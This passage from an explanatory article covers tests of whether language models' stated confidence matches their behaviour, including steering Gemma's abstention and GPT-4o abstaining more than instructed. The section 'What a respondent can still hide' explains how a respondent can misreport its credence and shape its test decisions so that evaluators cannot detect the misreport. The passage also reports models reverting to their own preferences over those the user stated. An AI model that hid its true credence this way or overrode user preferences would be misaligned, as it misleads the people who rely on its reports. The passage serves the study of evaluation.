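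For the intervention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity is open to researchers. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only weakly preferred it, and calculated the difference in average activity between the two sets. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, as the model worked on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions without intervention. At the strongest settings, adding the difference lowered this to 7%, and subtracting it raised it to 67%.

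The intervention clearly changed what Gemma did, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The two groups of questions also differed in the average probability Gemma gave to abstaining, which was 12% in one and 27% in the other. The pattern may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, and strengthening or weakening that tendency would change the abstention rate even if confidence had no effect.

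Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the four answers. But their measure of this shift includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is nearly the same as the behaviour they want to explain. A pattern taken from the first round, when the model could not abstain, would give stronger evidence.

In a final round, the models were told to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained much more than instructed. When the rescaled probability of its answer was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Taking 46% as its credence would put that credence far below the accuracy of these answers, which were right about four times in five.

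With the prompt used for the other models, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. As in Moon's experiments, the switch point depended partly on the wording of the rule.

### What a respondent can still hide

Yamin and colleagues prove that their two tests are as strong as possible for someone who sees only reports, choices and outcomes, and knows nothing about the respondent's preferences. If a respondent passes both, some nearly rational agent who honestly held the reported probabilities would have produced the same data, though the respondent herself could be a different kind of agent. A "nearly rational" agent tends towards the actions it expects to be best but may choose partly at random or out of habit.

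The respondent who reports half her credence acts whenever she believes that rain is more likely than not, which is when her report is above 0.25. An honest respondent who thought being caught in the rain was three times as bad as a false alarm would also act when her report was above 0.25. Without knowing what each wants, the researcher can't tell the two respondents apart.

Stating the stakes of each decision would expose her if she still acted on what she believed, because at even stakes she would act despite having reported 0.3. But she can hide her credence by also making her test decisions as if the lower number were true. Her switch points would then match her reports exactly. She would lose a little on each test decision, but that may be worth it to her if the researcher will rely on her reports for something more important.

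A decision test also has its own payoff rule, which the respondent may not know or accept. If the researcher asks a model whether it would diagnose a patient without saying how bad each kind of error is, the model has to guess. Stating this doesn't always solve the problem, since the models in RiskEval hardly responded to it. Sun and colleagues cite another study by Yamin's group, in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of using the ones the user specified.

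When a respondent reports 0.8 but has a switch point of 0.65, the researcher may be wrong about the scoring rule she had in mind when she reported, or about the stakes she had in mind when she chose. Decisions about events with known probabilities help the researcher check the stakes. If her switch point is 0.8 for drawing a red ball from an urn in which eight of the ten balls are red, she probably accepts the stated stakes, and her switch point of 0.65 for rain is then better evidence that she believes the probability of rain is close to 0.65.
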